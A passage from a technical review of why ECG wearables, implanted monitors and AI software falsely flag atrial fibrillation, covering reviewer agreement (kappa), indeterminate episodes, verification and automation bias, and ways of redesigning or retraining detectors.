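A rough calculation suggests that this delay could explain many of the clear patches. If the 84% PPV for alerts that coincided with a patch recording also applied to the original alerts, 378 of the 450 people would have had AF at the time and only 72 would have had a false alert. The other 225 people with a clear patch would have had AF that did not return while they wore it. The true number of such people is probably lower, because people who have a second alert during a week of wearing the patch are likely to have more AF than the rest. Still, follow-up also suggests that some people with a clear patch had real AF. Of the 249 who provided information, 76 (31%) said they were later diagnosed with AF.

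The number of PACs is another reason for doubt. At 70 beats a minute, a person whose PACs make up 1% of beats has about 1,000 a day, or less than one a minute. Unless they came in clusters, they would be unlikely to make five tachograms irregular. By comparison, the seven people with false optical alerts in the study by Bacevicius and colleagues had a median of 13 early beats a minute.

Apple (2020) provides better evidence in *Using Apple Watch for Arrhythmia Detection*, a paper on its own products. It describes a smaller group of Heart Study participants, 57 of whom received an alert while wearing the patch. Two specialists classified the ECG strips without knowing how the watch had classified the pulse, and a third settled disagreements. Of the 57, 45 had AF, 11 had a different arrhythmia that Apple considered clinically relevant, and one had neither. So 11 of the 12 people with false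 alerts (92%) had another arrhythmia, compared with 40% of the people with clear patches in the later analysis. Apple does not say which arrhythmias the 11 had.

*Detection of Atrial Fibrillation in a Large Population Using Wearable Devices* (Lubitz, Faranesh and colleagues, 2022) tested a Fitbit algorithm that issues an alert only after at least 30 minutes of irregular pulse. Of 225 people who had an alert during a readable ECG patch recording, four did not have AF, even fewer than in the Apple study. The two studies together enrolled about 875,000 people, but these analyses contain only 16 false alerts with a simultaneous ECG, too few to rank the causes reliably.

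### How often a rhythm triggers a flag

The counts above give the share of false flags that each rhythm causes, not the chance that a recording of that rhythm will trigger one. To measure that chance, researchers have to test the detector on people known to have the rhythm, including those whose recordings it does not flag.

The two quantities are linked by a simple formula:

false flags from a rhythm = recordings of that rhythm × chance that each one triggers a flag

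A rhythm can therefore deceive a detector often and still cause few false flags, if few people have it. The reverse is also possible.

Apple reports how often version 2.0 of its ECG app misclassified several rhythms as atrial fibrillation in tests. Some of its percentages exclude recordings that the app could not classify, so the last column converts them to a share of all recordings.

| Rhythm or conduction problem | Unclassified | AF, as a share of classified recordings | AF, as a share of all recordings |
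|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent PACs | 19.8% | 23.5% | 18.8% |
| Mixed rhythm | 46.5% | 29.7% | 15.9% |
| Frequent PVCs | 48.8% | 24.1% | 12.3% |
| Bundle branch block | Not given | Not given | 7.9% |
| AT | Not given | Not given | 7.7% |
| First-degree atrioventricular block | 10.2% | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| Bigeminy | 92.5% | Not given | At most 7.5% |

When the app gives a result, it mistakes frequent PACs and PVCs for AF about equally often. PVCs produce fewer false flags overall because the app gives no result for nearly half of those recordings. It almost never classifies bigeminy. Withholding a result reduces false flags, but a user who keeps getting "inconclusive" may still ask a doctor to look at the trace.

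Bundle branch block is a surprising entry because it does not make the heartbeat irregular. It delays activation in part of the ventricles, which widens the QRS complex. Apple offers no explanation. Some of these people may also have had extra beats, or the wide complexes may have interfered with beat detection.

Apple does not say how many recordings of each rhythm it tested, so the 7.7% figure for AT could be very imprecise. It could come from one error in 13 recordings or 100 errors in 1,300.

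Suppose a clinic receives 2,430 watch ECGs from people without AF. The numbers of recordings below are invented, but the false-flag rates come from Apple. The rate for ordinary sinus rhythm comes from Apple's separate validation study, in which the app reported AF in three of 470 recordings.

| Rhythm | Recordings | Chance of a false AF flag | Expected false flags | Share of false flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
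| Frequent PACs | 300 | 18.8% | 57 | 67% |
| Frequent PVCs | 100 | 12.3% | 12 | 15% |
| AT | 30 | 7.7% | 2 | 3% |
| Ordinary sinus rhythm | 2,000 | 0.6% | 13 | 15% |

The app would classify about 241 of the 300 recordings with frequent PACs and label 23.5% of those AF, giving 57 false flags. PACs cause about 25 times as many false flags as AT because there are ten times as many recordings with PACs, and each is about two and a half times as likely to trigger a false flag. Ordinary sinus rhythm causes six times as many false flags as AT, even though the app misclassifies it less than 1% of the time.

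In a clinic that treats AT, AT could cause more false flags than frequent PACs. With 300 recordings of AT and 30 of frequent PACs, the app would produce about 23 false flags from AT and six from PACs, with no change in its accuracy on either rhythm.

Apple's validation study shows the same effect with real recordings. The app reported AF in three of the 470 traces that specialists judged to be sinus rhythm and in 37 of the 69 they judged to be some "other" rhythm. The other rhythms made up 13% of these traces but caused 37 of the 40 false flags. A few of the 37 may have been AF at a very fast or slow rate, because Apple put traces with heart rates outside the app's range in the "other" group. Apple's reported specificity of 99.3% covers only sinus rhythm. Including the other rhythms that the app classified would lower it to about 92%.

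Two smaller studies also allow a comparison between rhythms. Bacevicius and colleagues tested an optical detector on 40 people with mostly PACs and 88 with mostly PVCs. It wrongly reported AF in four people in the PAC group (10%) and three in the PVC group (3%). The counts are similar only because the researchers recruited more than twice as many people with PVCs.

The other study, which MDedge reports, tested an Apple Watch on 734 patients at a hospital in Bordeaux. The risk of a false AF result was 2.9 times as high in patients with premature beats as in those without them. It was 3.7 times as high with a poorly functioning sinus node and 7.8 times as high with atrioventricular block. But only 21 patients had second- or third-degree block, so it could not have caused many false AF results. The ratios are very uncertain, because the watch gave a false AF result to only seven of the 539 patients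 in sinus rhythm.

### Which cause leads in which group

The table below brings together the counts that had an ECG from the time of the flag.

| Device and people | Source | Leading causes of false flags | Unit counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implant, known AF, non-athletes | Letnes and colleagues | PACs 44%, artefact or other 28% | Episodes |
| Implant, known AF, endurance athletes | Letnes and colleagues | Artefact or other 44%, PACs 41% | Episodes |
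| Implant, unexplained stroke | Wouters and colleagues | Labelled sinus rhythm 82%, extra beats 16% | Episodes |
| 12-lead ECG software, primary care | Lindow and colleagues | PACs 53%, PVCs 10%, second-degree block 10% | People |
| Optical wrist sensor, many people with extra beats | Bacevicius and colleagues | PACs 4 of 7, PVCs 3 of 7 | People |
| Optical alert from an Apple Watch | Apple | Another arrhythmia, 11 of 12 | People |

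For an older patient, PACs are the best first guess on an implant or a 12-lead ECG. They are probably the best guess on a watch too, but there is little evidence for this. Sinus arrhythmia accounts for a small share of cases overall, but it deserves more suspicion in a patient under 50. During exercise, artefact is by far the most likely explanation on an implant.

AT and flutter are minor causes of false AF flags in every count that lists them, usually accounting for under 5% each. The evidence is weaker for AT because few forms record it separately. Even when a rhythm's share is low, the chance of error on each recording can be fairly high, as Apple's 7.7% shows.

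### Counting episodes or counting patients

The most common cause can depend on whether episodes or patients are counted, because one patient can have hundreds of false flags with the same cause. Suppose that a monitor counts T waves in one patient and produces 90 false flags, while nine other patients have one false flag each, all due to PACs. T waves then cause 91% of the false flags, but PACs are the cause in nine of the ten patients.

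In REMOTE, the monitors flagged 2,988 episodes of rhythms other than AF, and 2,653 of them (89%) were labelled "atrial tachycardia" (AT). All 2,653 came from one person, and the monitoring team rejected the label, so the episode count is not evidence that AT was the most common of these arrhythmias in stroke patients.

The effect on the AF flags in that trial was smaller but still noticeable. Extra beats accounted for 16% of the labelled false positives but occurred in three of the 10 patients with flags. The systematic review of implants found the same concentration on a larger scale. False alarms made up about 60% of all transmissions but came from a fifth of patients.

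To plan staffing, a clinic needs the count by episode, because someone has to read every strip. If a few patients produce most of the false flags, reprogramming their monitors may save more time than a better algorithm. A developer who wants a detector to work for new patients should give more weight to the count by patient, because a cause that affects many people is more likely to recur in the next group than one patient's badly placed implant. Researchers can also combine the two counts by calculating each cause's share within each patient and then averaging across patients, as they do for PPV. In the invented example, that average would be 90% for PACs and 10% for T waves.

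## Where reviewers disagree and what review cannot show

Two reviewers may classify the same flagged recording differently. In the Norwegian study of implanted monitors, Letnes and colleagues sent 125 doubtful episodes to a second reader, who agreed with the first on 84 (67%). Some of that agreement was due to chance, since two people guessing at random between two options would agree about half the time.

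### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the readers always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts. Chance agreement depends on how often each reader gives each answer. If one calls AF in 60% of episodes and the other in 40%, they would both say AF by chance in 24% and both say "not AF" in another 24%, so their chance agreement is 48%.

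For the doubtful episodes, Letnes and colleagues report a kappa of 0.38, conventionally described as "fair" agreement. Rearranging the formula gives the chance agreement:

(0.672 − 0.38) ÷ (1 − 0.38) = 0.47

The readers therefore gained about 20 of the 53 percentage points available above chance.

A chance agreement below 0.5 also shows that the readers leaned in different directions. With two possible answers, it can occur only if one round of reading called AF in more than half the episodes and the other in fewer than half. This reconstructed table fits the published figures:

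| | Second reading: AF | Second reading: not AF | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading: AF | 42 | 35 | 77 |
| First reading: not AF | 6 | 42 | 48 |
| Total | 48 | 77 | 125 |

The true counts may differ, and most of the disagreements could have gone in the opposite direction. But if the calculation used only these two answers, at least 35 of the 41 disagreements must have gone in the same direction to give a kappa of 0.38. Random errors would have split more evenly. Perhaps unsure first readers left the device's AF label in place and expected a colleague to overrule it, but the published figures are not enough to confirm that.

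The kappa covers only the 4% of episodes that the first readers found hardest, so agreement across the whole set was probably much better. Nobody measured it, because the other 2,916 episodes had one reader each. Briosa e Gala and colleagues instead had a random 10% of their ECGs read again, which can also expose mistakes by confident readers. Doing the same in Norway would have required about 290 extra readings.

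Kappa also depends on the mix of recordings. In the SAFER feasibility study, two cardiologists agreed on 86% of the 1,843 ECGs they both labelled, but Hibbitt and colleagues calculated a kappa of 0.51. Most of the ECGs did not show AF, so the agreement expected by chance was 72%. The cardiologists agreed more often on ECGs that the software had not marked as possible AF than on those it had (93% versus 83%), but the kappa was lower (0.23 versus 0.53). Kappas are therefore hard to compare between studies if AF was much more common in one than in the other.

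### Agreement on different labels

In the same SAFER data, the cardiologists agreed more on some answers than on others. The last column of the table below shows their agreement on each answer, calculated as twice the number of ECGs for which both gave that answer, divided by the total number of times the two cardiologists gave it.

| Answer | Cardiologist 1 | Cardiologist 2 | Both, on the same ECG | Agreement on this answer |
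|---|---|---|---|---|
| AF | 235 | 179 | 144 | 70% |
| Not AF | 1,489 | 1,601 | 1,424 | 92% |
| Cannot exclude AF | 119 | 63 | 19 | 21% |

The label "cannot exclude AF" mostly reflected one reader's doubt. The two cardiologists, both highly experienced with handheld recordings, also differed in how readily they diagnosed AF. Of the 190 people they reviewed, one diagnosed AF in 72 and the other in 50. For 31 people, one cardiologist diagnosed AF and the other non-AF, and the same cardiologist made the AF diagnosis in 26 of those cases.

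The two cardiologists disagreed about some of the same rhythms that detectors misclassify. On one ECG, one diagnosed AF and the other saw frequent premature atrial contractions (PACs). On another, one diagnosed AF and the other atrial tachycardia, though they later settled on AF. Poor signals made agreement much worse, with a kappa of 0.13 on low-quality ECGs and 0.55 on the rest. More recordings seemed to help. The cardiologists agreed on 80% of people with at least 67 adequate ECGs and 53% of those with fewer. At four recordings a day, collecting 67 adequate ECGs takes at least 17 days.

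Naming the exact rhythm can be harder than deciding whether it is AF. Li, Aguirre and colleagues (2024), in *An Electrocardiogram Foundation Model Built on over 10 Million Recordings*, tested this while evaluating a neural network called ECGFounder. Three cardiologists agreed on reference labels for 523 ECGs from 523 patients, all recorded with 12 leads. Four other cardiologists then read the same ECGs, with these average scores:

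| Label | ECGs with this label | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AF | 59 | 80% | 98% | 0.80 |
| Premature ventricular contractions | 40 | 85% | 99.6% | 0.90 |
| PACs | 19 | 58% | 99% | 0.61 |
| Atrial flutter | 19 | 57% | 99% | 0.51 |
| Sinus arrhythmia | 6 | 54% | 98% | 0.32 |

F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value (PPV) in one score, which reaches 1 only if both are perfect. The score for sinus arrhythmia is low, but it comes from only six ECGs. The four readers identified it in 13 of 24 readings. Judging by the specificity, each reader also marked sinus arrhythmia on about 11 other ECGs, so most of their sinus arrhythmia labels did not match the reference. Some of these mismatches may reflect habit rather than error, because cardiologists may differ on how much normal variation is worth reporting.

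The readers' scores are probably too high, because Li and colleagues removed any reference label on which the three cardiologists could not agree. Their table may also contain an error, since it gives the readers identical scores for "sinus rhythm" and "normal sinus rhythm" although the numbers of ECGs differ. The readers still scored poorly on flutter and PACs with 12 leads, and most reviewers of AF flags have only one, so those reviewers may do worse.

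In the Norwegian study, Letnes and colleagues report a kappa for whether AF was present, but none for the choice between PACs, sinus arrhythmia and the other findings. Two readers could agree that a flag was false and still disagree about its cause, so the size of the reading error in the 44% share for PACs in non-athletes is unknown.

### Episodes that reviewers cannot classify

Reviewers sometimes cannot classify a recording, and how those recordings are handled can change a device's apparent accuracy. The clearest example is the four-manufacturer review of 2,659 episodes mentioned earlier, which Implicity presented at the 2026 congress of the European Heart Rhythm Association (EHRA). The company's press release, *EHRA 2026 Studies Reveal Why False Positives Persist* (2026), reports that 32.9% of episodes from devices with the manufacturer's own AI were non-actionable and 30.6% were indeterminate,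 compared with 45.4% and 20.1% from the other devices.

*Performance of a cloud-based AI solution for reducing false positive alerts*, a related abstract by Varma, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), has an author employed by Implicity, which sells alert-filtering software. An independent committee reviewed the episodes, which came from 1,710 patients at 30 centres. The researchers included at least one episode of each type of event that each device had detected, so rare events probably make up a larger share of the sample than of a clinic's usual queue.

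The abstract counts 2,073 episodes as interpretable. This excludes episodes that the committee labelled "uninterpretable" or "uncertain SVT" (a supraventricular tachycardia it could not identify). These two labels appear to make up the "indeterminate" group. Implicity (2026) later reported that 483 episodes came from AI-equipped devices. With that number, the published percentages give about 585 indeterminate episodes in total, almost exactly the 586 that the abstract leaves out. "Uninterpretable" suggests a bad signal, whereas an "uncertain SVT" could be real AF, but Varma and colleagues do not report how many episodes received each label.

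If the remaining episodes (36.5% with the manufacturer's AI and 34.5% without it) count as true, the PPV depends on what happens to the indeterminate ones:

| Treatment of indeterminate episodes | PPV with manufacturer's AI | PPV without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 52.6% | 43.2% | 9.4 points |
| Count them as false | 36.5% | 34.5% | 2.0 points |
| Count them as true | 67.1% | 54.6% | 12.5 points |

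Excluding indeterminate episodes, for example, gives the AI-equipped devices a PPV of 36.5 ÷ (36.5 + 32.9), or 52.6%. Implicity's accuracy figures for its own filter also exclude these episodes. The manufacturers' AI looks clearly useful in two of the three rows, but the difference in the third is small enough to be chance. These PPVs cover every type of arrhythmia, not AF alone.

The indeterminate share may be higher on AI-equipped devices because the AI removes the obvious errors, so hard cases make up more of what remains. Niraj Varma of the Cleveland Clinic, the abstract's first author, said in Implicity's later release that the false positives left on these devices are often subtler and more ambiguous. The comparison cannot separate this effect from differences between the devices, such as signal quality.

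In *Accuracy of implantable loop recorders*, by Kamsani, Middeldorp and colleagues, trained physicians adjudicated 25,826 alerts from 1,140 patients. Among the false AF or atrial tachycardia alerts from Biotronik monitors, extra beats explained 75.8%, and only 3.7% had an indeterminate cause. Because the physicians had already ruled these alerts false, the 3.7% does not measure how often they could not tell whether AF was present.

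Wadhwa, a co-author of the EHRA abstract, told HCPLive (2026) that people keep giving different answers, whereas a properly trained AI always gives the same one. Consistency is useful, but an algorithm can repeat the same mistake every time, and it may have been trained on labels that people disagreed about. For an ambiguous strip, "indeterminate" may be the most accurate label. Studies should therefore report true, false and indeterminate counts separately, so that readers can calculate all three PPVs.

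### AF in recordings that nobody reviews

Verification bias occurs when a tool's own output determines which recordings receive a reference label, as it does when clinicians review only flags.

In *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* (Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues, 2025), trained medical students read all 526 ECGs, whatever the software had reported, and two cardiologists then checked their readings without seeing the software's interpretation. The software had reported 41 rhythm disturbances that were not there and missed 33 that were. A team that reviewed only the reported disturbances could have found all 41 false reports but might have found none of the 33 missed disturbances. One missed case was a 70-year-old woman with coarse AF, which the software labelled as sinus rhythm with atrioventricular block and premature ventricular beats.

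*Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) analysed 49,889 automated reports that doctors at a Los Angeles hospital had altered. The doctors deleted abnormal-rhythm terms 4,971 times and added them 6,589 times. They deleted 28% of the terms that were present and added 1% of those that were absent, but additions outnumbered deletions because far more terms were absent. Replacing one rhythm with another counts as both a deletion and an addition, so not every addition was an arrhythmia that the software had missed completely.

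Reviewing a random sample of unflagged recordings can help estimate how much AF was missed. *Interrater agreement in atrial fibrillation diagnosis using one-week single-lead patch ECG monitoring* (Haraldsen, Boskovic and colleagues, 2026) describes such a review of 200 week-long recordings that the Norwegian screening trial NORSCREEN had classified as normal rhythm. Two cardiologists reread them, with a third to settle disagreements, and found AF in two of the recordings. The first reading had attributed the irregularity in both to frequent PACs. At that 1% rate, 10,000 apparently clear recordings would include 100 missed cases, but with only two cases in the sample, the true number could plausibly be from about 10 to 360.

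Small samples of unflagged recordings give unstable estimates of sensitivity. The hypothetical detector in the first section flagged 95 recordings with AF and missed five among the 815 it left unflagged, so its sensitivity was 95%. Reviewers who sample 100 of the 815 have about a 52% chance of finding no AF, and they would then estimate sensitivity at 100%. If they find one case, they would estimate that the detector missed about eight, for a sensitivity of 92%. Two cases would lower the estimate to 85%.

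Reviewers must read about 3,000 unflagged recordings and find no AF to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 contains it. That would take 28 hours at 34 seconds each, the average time that Bisignani and colleagues measured for implant strips. Week-long recordings would take much longer. Reviewers usually cannot sample the rhythms that an implant leaves unflagged, because the device does not store a trace of every one. Checking them requires the patient to wear a separate continuous recorder at the same time.

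### Readers who see the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence contradicts it. *Black Box Warning*, a review of AI in infectious disease consultations, cites a study of ECGs that software had wrongly labelled AF. The review reports that clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and that 10% led to unnecessary anticoagulants and drugs for controlling heart rhythm. These figures show that clinicians sometimes failed to correct the software, but not how many would have made the same mistake without it.

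*The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (Southern and Arnsten, 2009) reports a randomised experiment in which some trainee doctors received an ECG with a wrong computer interpretation. The wrong interpretation did not change how they read the ECG, but it did affect the treatment they recommended. Among doctors who thought the ECG showed a poor blood supply to the heart, 54% of those given the wrong interpretation recommended a procedure to restore blood flow, compared with 25% of the others. The experiment used a single ECG, did not concern AF, and only just reached statistical significance, but it suggests that checking readers' labels alone may miss some of the machine's influence.

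Experience may not be enough to keep reviewers from accepting a false flag. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The effect could be smaller for AF flags. The first ten suggestions in the experiment were all correct, which encouraged trust, whereas a clinician who rejects half of all flags has good reason to doubt the next one. That doubt could also lead a tired reader to dismiss real AF because the previous 20 flags were false.

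A study can avoid both effects by hiding the machine's answer and mixing flagged recordings with unflagged ones. Mixing them adds work, but the same 3,000 unflagged recordings could be used both to check for missed AF and to blind the readers.

Blinding reviewers to the machine's answer also removes help that is often useful. In *The role of computerized diagnostic proposals*, 30 junior doctors read 100 ECGs with and without suggested diagnoses. They were more accurate overall with suggestions, even though half of the single suggestions were deliberately wrong. Some of the gain may have come from a separate multiple-choice round, in which one of four suggestions was always correct. Hiding the machine's answer therefore makes sense when creating reference labels, but not necessarily in routine care. A clinic could ask readers to record their own answer before they see the machine's.

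### What a single lead can show

Even a careful, blinded reader may lack the evidence to decide, because P waves can be too small to see in a single lead. Pipilas, Khurshid and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy and variability of cardiologist interpretation of single lead electrocardiograms*, tested 15 cardiologists on recordings from the VITAL-AF screening trial. Hibbitt and colleagues quote a sensitivity of 77.4% and a specificity of 73.0% compared with 12-lead ECGs. Pairs of cardiologists agreed on 69% of the recordings.

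Errors of this size can be invisible in a PPV. Suppose that readers with the same accuracy review 100 flags, 50 of which truly show AF:

| | Reader says AF | Reader says not AF | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True AF | 39 | 11 | 50 |
| Not AF | 13 | 37 | 50 |
| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

The readers would report a PPV of 52%, close to the true 50%, because their errors in the two directions nearly cancel. But 24 of the 100 labels would be wrong, and 11 of the 48 alerts they labeled false positives would be real AF.

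Other studies found much better accuracy. *Lead-I ECG for detecting atrial fibrillation in patients attending primary care*, a systematic review, pooled four studies and found that trained readers had a sensitivity of 93.9% and a specificity of 96.5%. Hibbitt and colleagues also cite a hospital study in which two senior cardiologists, with a third to settle disagreements, reached a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 99%. One lead can therefore be enough if the recording is good. Readers in large home-screening programmes often have worse recordings, made without supervision and with dry electrodes.

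How poor recordings are counted also affects these figures. *Mobile Phone–Based Use of the Photoplethysmography Technique to Detect Atrial Fibrillation* compares 657 single-lead recordings with 12-lead ECGs. Without the 45 poor-quality recordings, sensitivity was 92% and specificity 96%. Counting the poor recordings as normal rhythm lowered sensitivity to 87%, while counting them as possible AF lowered specificity to 89%.

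A 12-lead ECG recorded at the same moment can supply the missing evidence, but the recording is short and requires a clinic visit, so it will miss most intermittent AF. It works best for testing a device on people who are already in AF or have another known rhythm.

A patch worn alongside a watch or implant usually also has only one lead, but it covers more time and shows how an episode starts and stops, which helps a reader distinguish AF from a run of PACs. In NORSCREEN, the second review confirmed 194 of 200 AF diagnoses from week-long patch recordings. Of the other six, three were supraventricular tachycardia and three were normal rhythm with frequent PACs. Haraldsen and colleagues conclude that routine double reading is unnecessary for these recordings. But their second readers were not blinded to the first interpretation, which may have raised agreement, and they counted flutter as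 AF, which removed a common source of disagreement.

The extra recording costs money and takes staff time, and the patient has to wear another device for days. It also has to be running when the flag occurs, so it cannot settle doubts about flags already on file. For those flags, even a consensus panel like the ones in DRAI MARTINI can interpret only the existing trace, which won't show P waves that the electrodes never picked up.

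## Using reviewed errors to retrain or redesign the detector

Once a reviewer has ruled a flag false and identified its cause, an engineer can try to stop the detector from repeating the mistake. The cause determines which changes are worth trying. For example, training a neural network on more premature atrial contractions (PACs) will not help an implant that counts T waves as heartbeats. Most changes that remove false flags can also remove true ones, and AF that resembles the error is the most likely to be missed.

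| What reviewers found | Change to try | AF that the change could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Extra beats in a pattern | A rule that recognises the pattern of short and long intervals | AF whose intervals happen to fit the pattern |
| Sinus arrhythmia or runs of PACs, with P waves visible some of the time | Use P waves seen earlier in the same patient | Short AF episodes in a patient who also has these rhythms |
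| T or P waves counted as beats | A different sensing filter or threshold | AF with small R waves |
| Atrial tachycardia or flutter | A separate class for each rhythm | Coarse AF that looks like flutter |
| A brief burst of irregular beats | Analysis of a longer stretch of ECG | Brief AF |
| Noise | A quality check or a specialist model | AF in noisy recordings |

### Changing the rules

The 2017 revision of the Reveal LINQ's algorithm was a response to the intermittent failures of its P-wave check. Pürerfellner and colleagues gave the device a memory. Every two minutes it now calculates:

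AF score = irregularity − P-wave evidence − memory

The irregularity score comes from a plot of successive changes in the RR interval. The P-wave score is high when a single P wave, without flutter waves or noise, appears between two R waves. When the intervals are irregular but P waves are clear, the patient probably has sinus arrhythmia or extra beats. The memory score then rises, which lowers later AF scores too.

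In an example with invented numbers, the device flags AF at any score above 50. In one two-minute stretch, irregularity is 80 and P-wave evidence is 50, so the score is 30 and the memory rises to 20. In a later stretch, irregularity is again 80, but noise cuts the P-wave evidence to 15. The old algorithm would score this stretch 65 and flag it. The revised algorithm subtracts the memory, which lowers the score to 45, so it does not flag the stretch.

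The memory score returns to zero after a longer AF episode, or after a long period without irregular intervals or without P waves. This limits the risk that old evidence will keep the device from detecting new AF. The revision cannot help patients whose P waves the device never detects, because their score never rises.

Pürerfellner and colleagues compared the two versions with Holter recordings. The "diagnosis" setting in the table rejects extra beats more aggressively than the "monitoring" setting.

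| Recordings | False episodes, before and after | Reduction | True episodes, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development, monitoring setting | 112, 57 | 49% | 79, 79 |
| Development, diagnosis setting | 68, 36 | 47% | 76, 76 |
| First validation, monitoring setting | 253, 183 | 28% | 332, 330 |
| First validation, diagnosis setting | 196, 124 | 37% | 331, 328 |
| Second validation, device's own settings | 82, 42 | 49% | 106, 105 |

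The reductions were smaller in the first validation, as expected of an algorithm tuned on the development patients. Even these may be slightly overstated, because 24 of the 176 validation recordings were second Holters from patients in the development group. The second validation used different patients, but all 82 false episodes came from five of the 138, so the 49% figure is very uncertain. The team excluded flutter and AF shorter than two minutes, so the results do not cover brief AF, which the memory seems most likely to make the detector miss. Medtronic, which makes the monitor, funded the study and employed four of its authors.

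In the BioVAD study, reported in *Accuracy of atrial fibrillation detection by an insertable cardiac monitor*, the BIOMONITOR III flagged 97 episodes, and Holter recordings showed that 23 were false. Atrial extra beats caused 11 of the false detections, P waves counted as heartbeats caused another 11, and noise caused one. The researchers then used some of the stored strips to test two possible fixes on a test bench.

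The researchers handled the extra beats with Rhythm Check, a rule in a newer version of the monitor. It looks for a short interval and a long one that together equal two normal intervals, and treats both as stable. Premature ventricular beats usually fit this pattern. When a PAC resets the sinus node, the two intervals add up to less than two normal ones, by 120 milliseconds in the earlier example, so the rule can catch it only if it allows some tolerance. In the test, the rule rejected 78% of the false detections caused by atrial extra beats. To keep the monitor from counting P waves, the researchers switched the sensing to a setting called "T-wave suppression", which removed 90% of the errors.

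Neither percentage is possible with 11 episodes. Seven of nine and nine of ten would fit, and the researchers describe testing "several" episodes, not all of them. If those counts are right, the two changes together would remove 16 of the 23 false episodes and raise the positive predictive value (PPV) from 76% to 91%, provided that no true AF was lost. The bench test cannot show whether any was lost, because it used only false episodes. The strips were also one minute long, while the device takes two minutes to confirm AF. The researchers advise some scepticism about the results.

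After patients had ablation, the monitor captured 90.2% of their time in AF, compared with 98.6% before, because it rejected stretches in which the intervals between heartbeats became steadier. The researchers suggest a lower variability limit for some patients. This would detect more of this AF but would probably bring back some of the false alerts caused by extra beats.

### Retraining a network on its mistakes

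A neural network has no rules for an engineer to edit, so developers change its training data instead. The most direct method is to add reviewed false positives, labelled "not AF". These are called hard negatives, meaning examples without AF that the network gives a high AF score.

Hard negatives have a large influence on training because they receive large penalties. Developers assign each score a penalty that grows with its error, then adjust the network's weights to reduce the total. For a recording without AF, a common penalty is −ln(1 − p), where p is the network's AF score. A false flag with a score of 0.90 adds 2.30 to the total, while an easy recording with a score of 0.02 adds 0.02. Ten such false flags therefore add more than 1,000 such easy recordings.

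Some developers further increase the relative influence of misclassified recordings on training. In *A Novel end-to-end Digital Health System Using Deep Learning-based ECG Analysis*, Kontou, Miroshnikova and colleagues (2026) trained AI-HEART, a system for multi-day ECGs, with focal loss, which shrinks the penalty for recordings that the network already classifies well. A common version multiplies the penalty above by p², giving 1.87 for the false flag and about 0.000008 for the easy recording.

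Developers can also give the rhythms that imitate AF their own classes. A network trained only to label rhythms as AF or not AF may learn to treat any irregular rhythm as AF. Adding a class for sinus arrhythmia requires it to learn features that distinguish the two. AI-HEART has classes for sinus arrhythmia, flutter, supraventricular tachycardia, extra beats, several types of atrioventricular block and noise. *Deep neural network for atrial fibrillation and atrial tachycardia/atrial flutter classification* (2025), an abstract on implanted monitors, describes a network trained to separate AF from atrial tachycardia and atrial flutter. Its developers extracted features from the raw signal and from a copy with reduced QRS complexes, presumably to make atrial activity stand out.

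A detector with a separate class for each rhythm needs many reliably labelled examples of each. Cardiologists often disagree about sinus arrhythmia and PACs, and a network trained on their labels will learn some of that inconsistency. Kontou and colleagues look for bad labels with a tool that places similar ECG segments close together on a map. A segment labelled AF among a cluster of PACs is worth rereading, and the corrected label goes back into the training data. But if reviewers recheck only the labels that differ from the network's output, and can see that output, they may gradually change the reference labels to match it.

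Developers may instead train a specialist model for one difficult decision. DeepRhythmAI, the system tested in the DRAI MARTINI study, has one for asystole, a stop in the heartbeat, which can look much like a loose electrode because both flatten the trace. According to *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography*, the developers trained the specialist model on 11,670 strips with asystole or sinus arrest and 20,292 with noise or electrode faults. Six general models normally classify each beat, and the system averages their outputs. When the interval between beats exceeds two seconds, the system uses the specialist model's output in place of the average.

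Because the specialist model runs only on long intervals, it cannot change how other beats are classified. A similar model for AF might only distinguish AF from frequent PACs, and run only when the intervals are irregular. The paper does not compare the system with and without the asystole filter, so the filter's effect is unclear. DeepRhythmAI found all the asystole lasting at least 3.5 seconds that the study counted, but its PPV was 65.7%, compared with 91.2% for technicians. It produced about 15 false findings per 1,000 patients, while technicians produced two.

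### Using a longer stretch of ECG

A run of premature atrial contractions can fill a 30-second recording and look like AF, but the normal rhythm around it would distinguish it from AF. *Multi-Window Temporal Analysis for Enhanced Arrhythmia Classification* (Wang, Haverkamp and Strodthoff, 2025) describes S4ECG, a network built to use that context. One part of the network compresses each 30-second window into 512 numbers, and another processes the sequence of compressed windows together and then labels each one. The team tried sequences of up to 30 minutes.

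The table shows specificity for AF with sensitivity fixed at 90%. All the test databases are public, and in three of the five rows the network was trained on one database and tested on another.

| Trained on | Tested on | One 30-second window | 15 minutes of ECG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icentia11k | Icentia11k | 0.903 | 0.987 |
| LTAFDB | LTAFDB | 0.979 | 0.998 |
| Icentia11k | AFDB | 0.957 | 0.9998 |
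| Icentia11k | LTAFDB | 0.718 | 0.967 |
| Icentia11k | MITDB | 0.796 | 0.823 |

In the fourth row, the share of non-AF windows wrongly called AF falls from 28% to 3%, which would greatly reduce a reviewer's workload. The MITDB result is much weaker. The paper's abstract reports that specificity rose from 0.718–0.979 to 0.967–0.998, but the second range leaves out the 15-minute figure for MITDB. Specificity on MITDB is 0.974 with 20 minutes of context but only 0.793 with 25, which is lower than with a single window. MITDB covers only 47 patients for half an hour each, so some of this variation is probably noise. Choosing the best context length separately for each test set would make the method look better than it is.

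A network with sensitivity fixed at 90% could still miss many short AF episodes, because long episodes supply most of the AF windows. Short episodes are harder to detect because the normal rhythm around them lowers the network's estimated probability of AF. S4ECG also uses the ECG from both before and after each window, so a live alert would have to wait for the later part.

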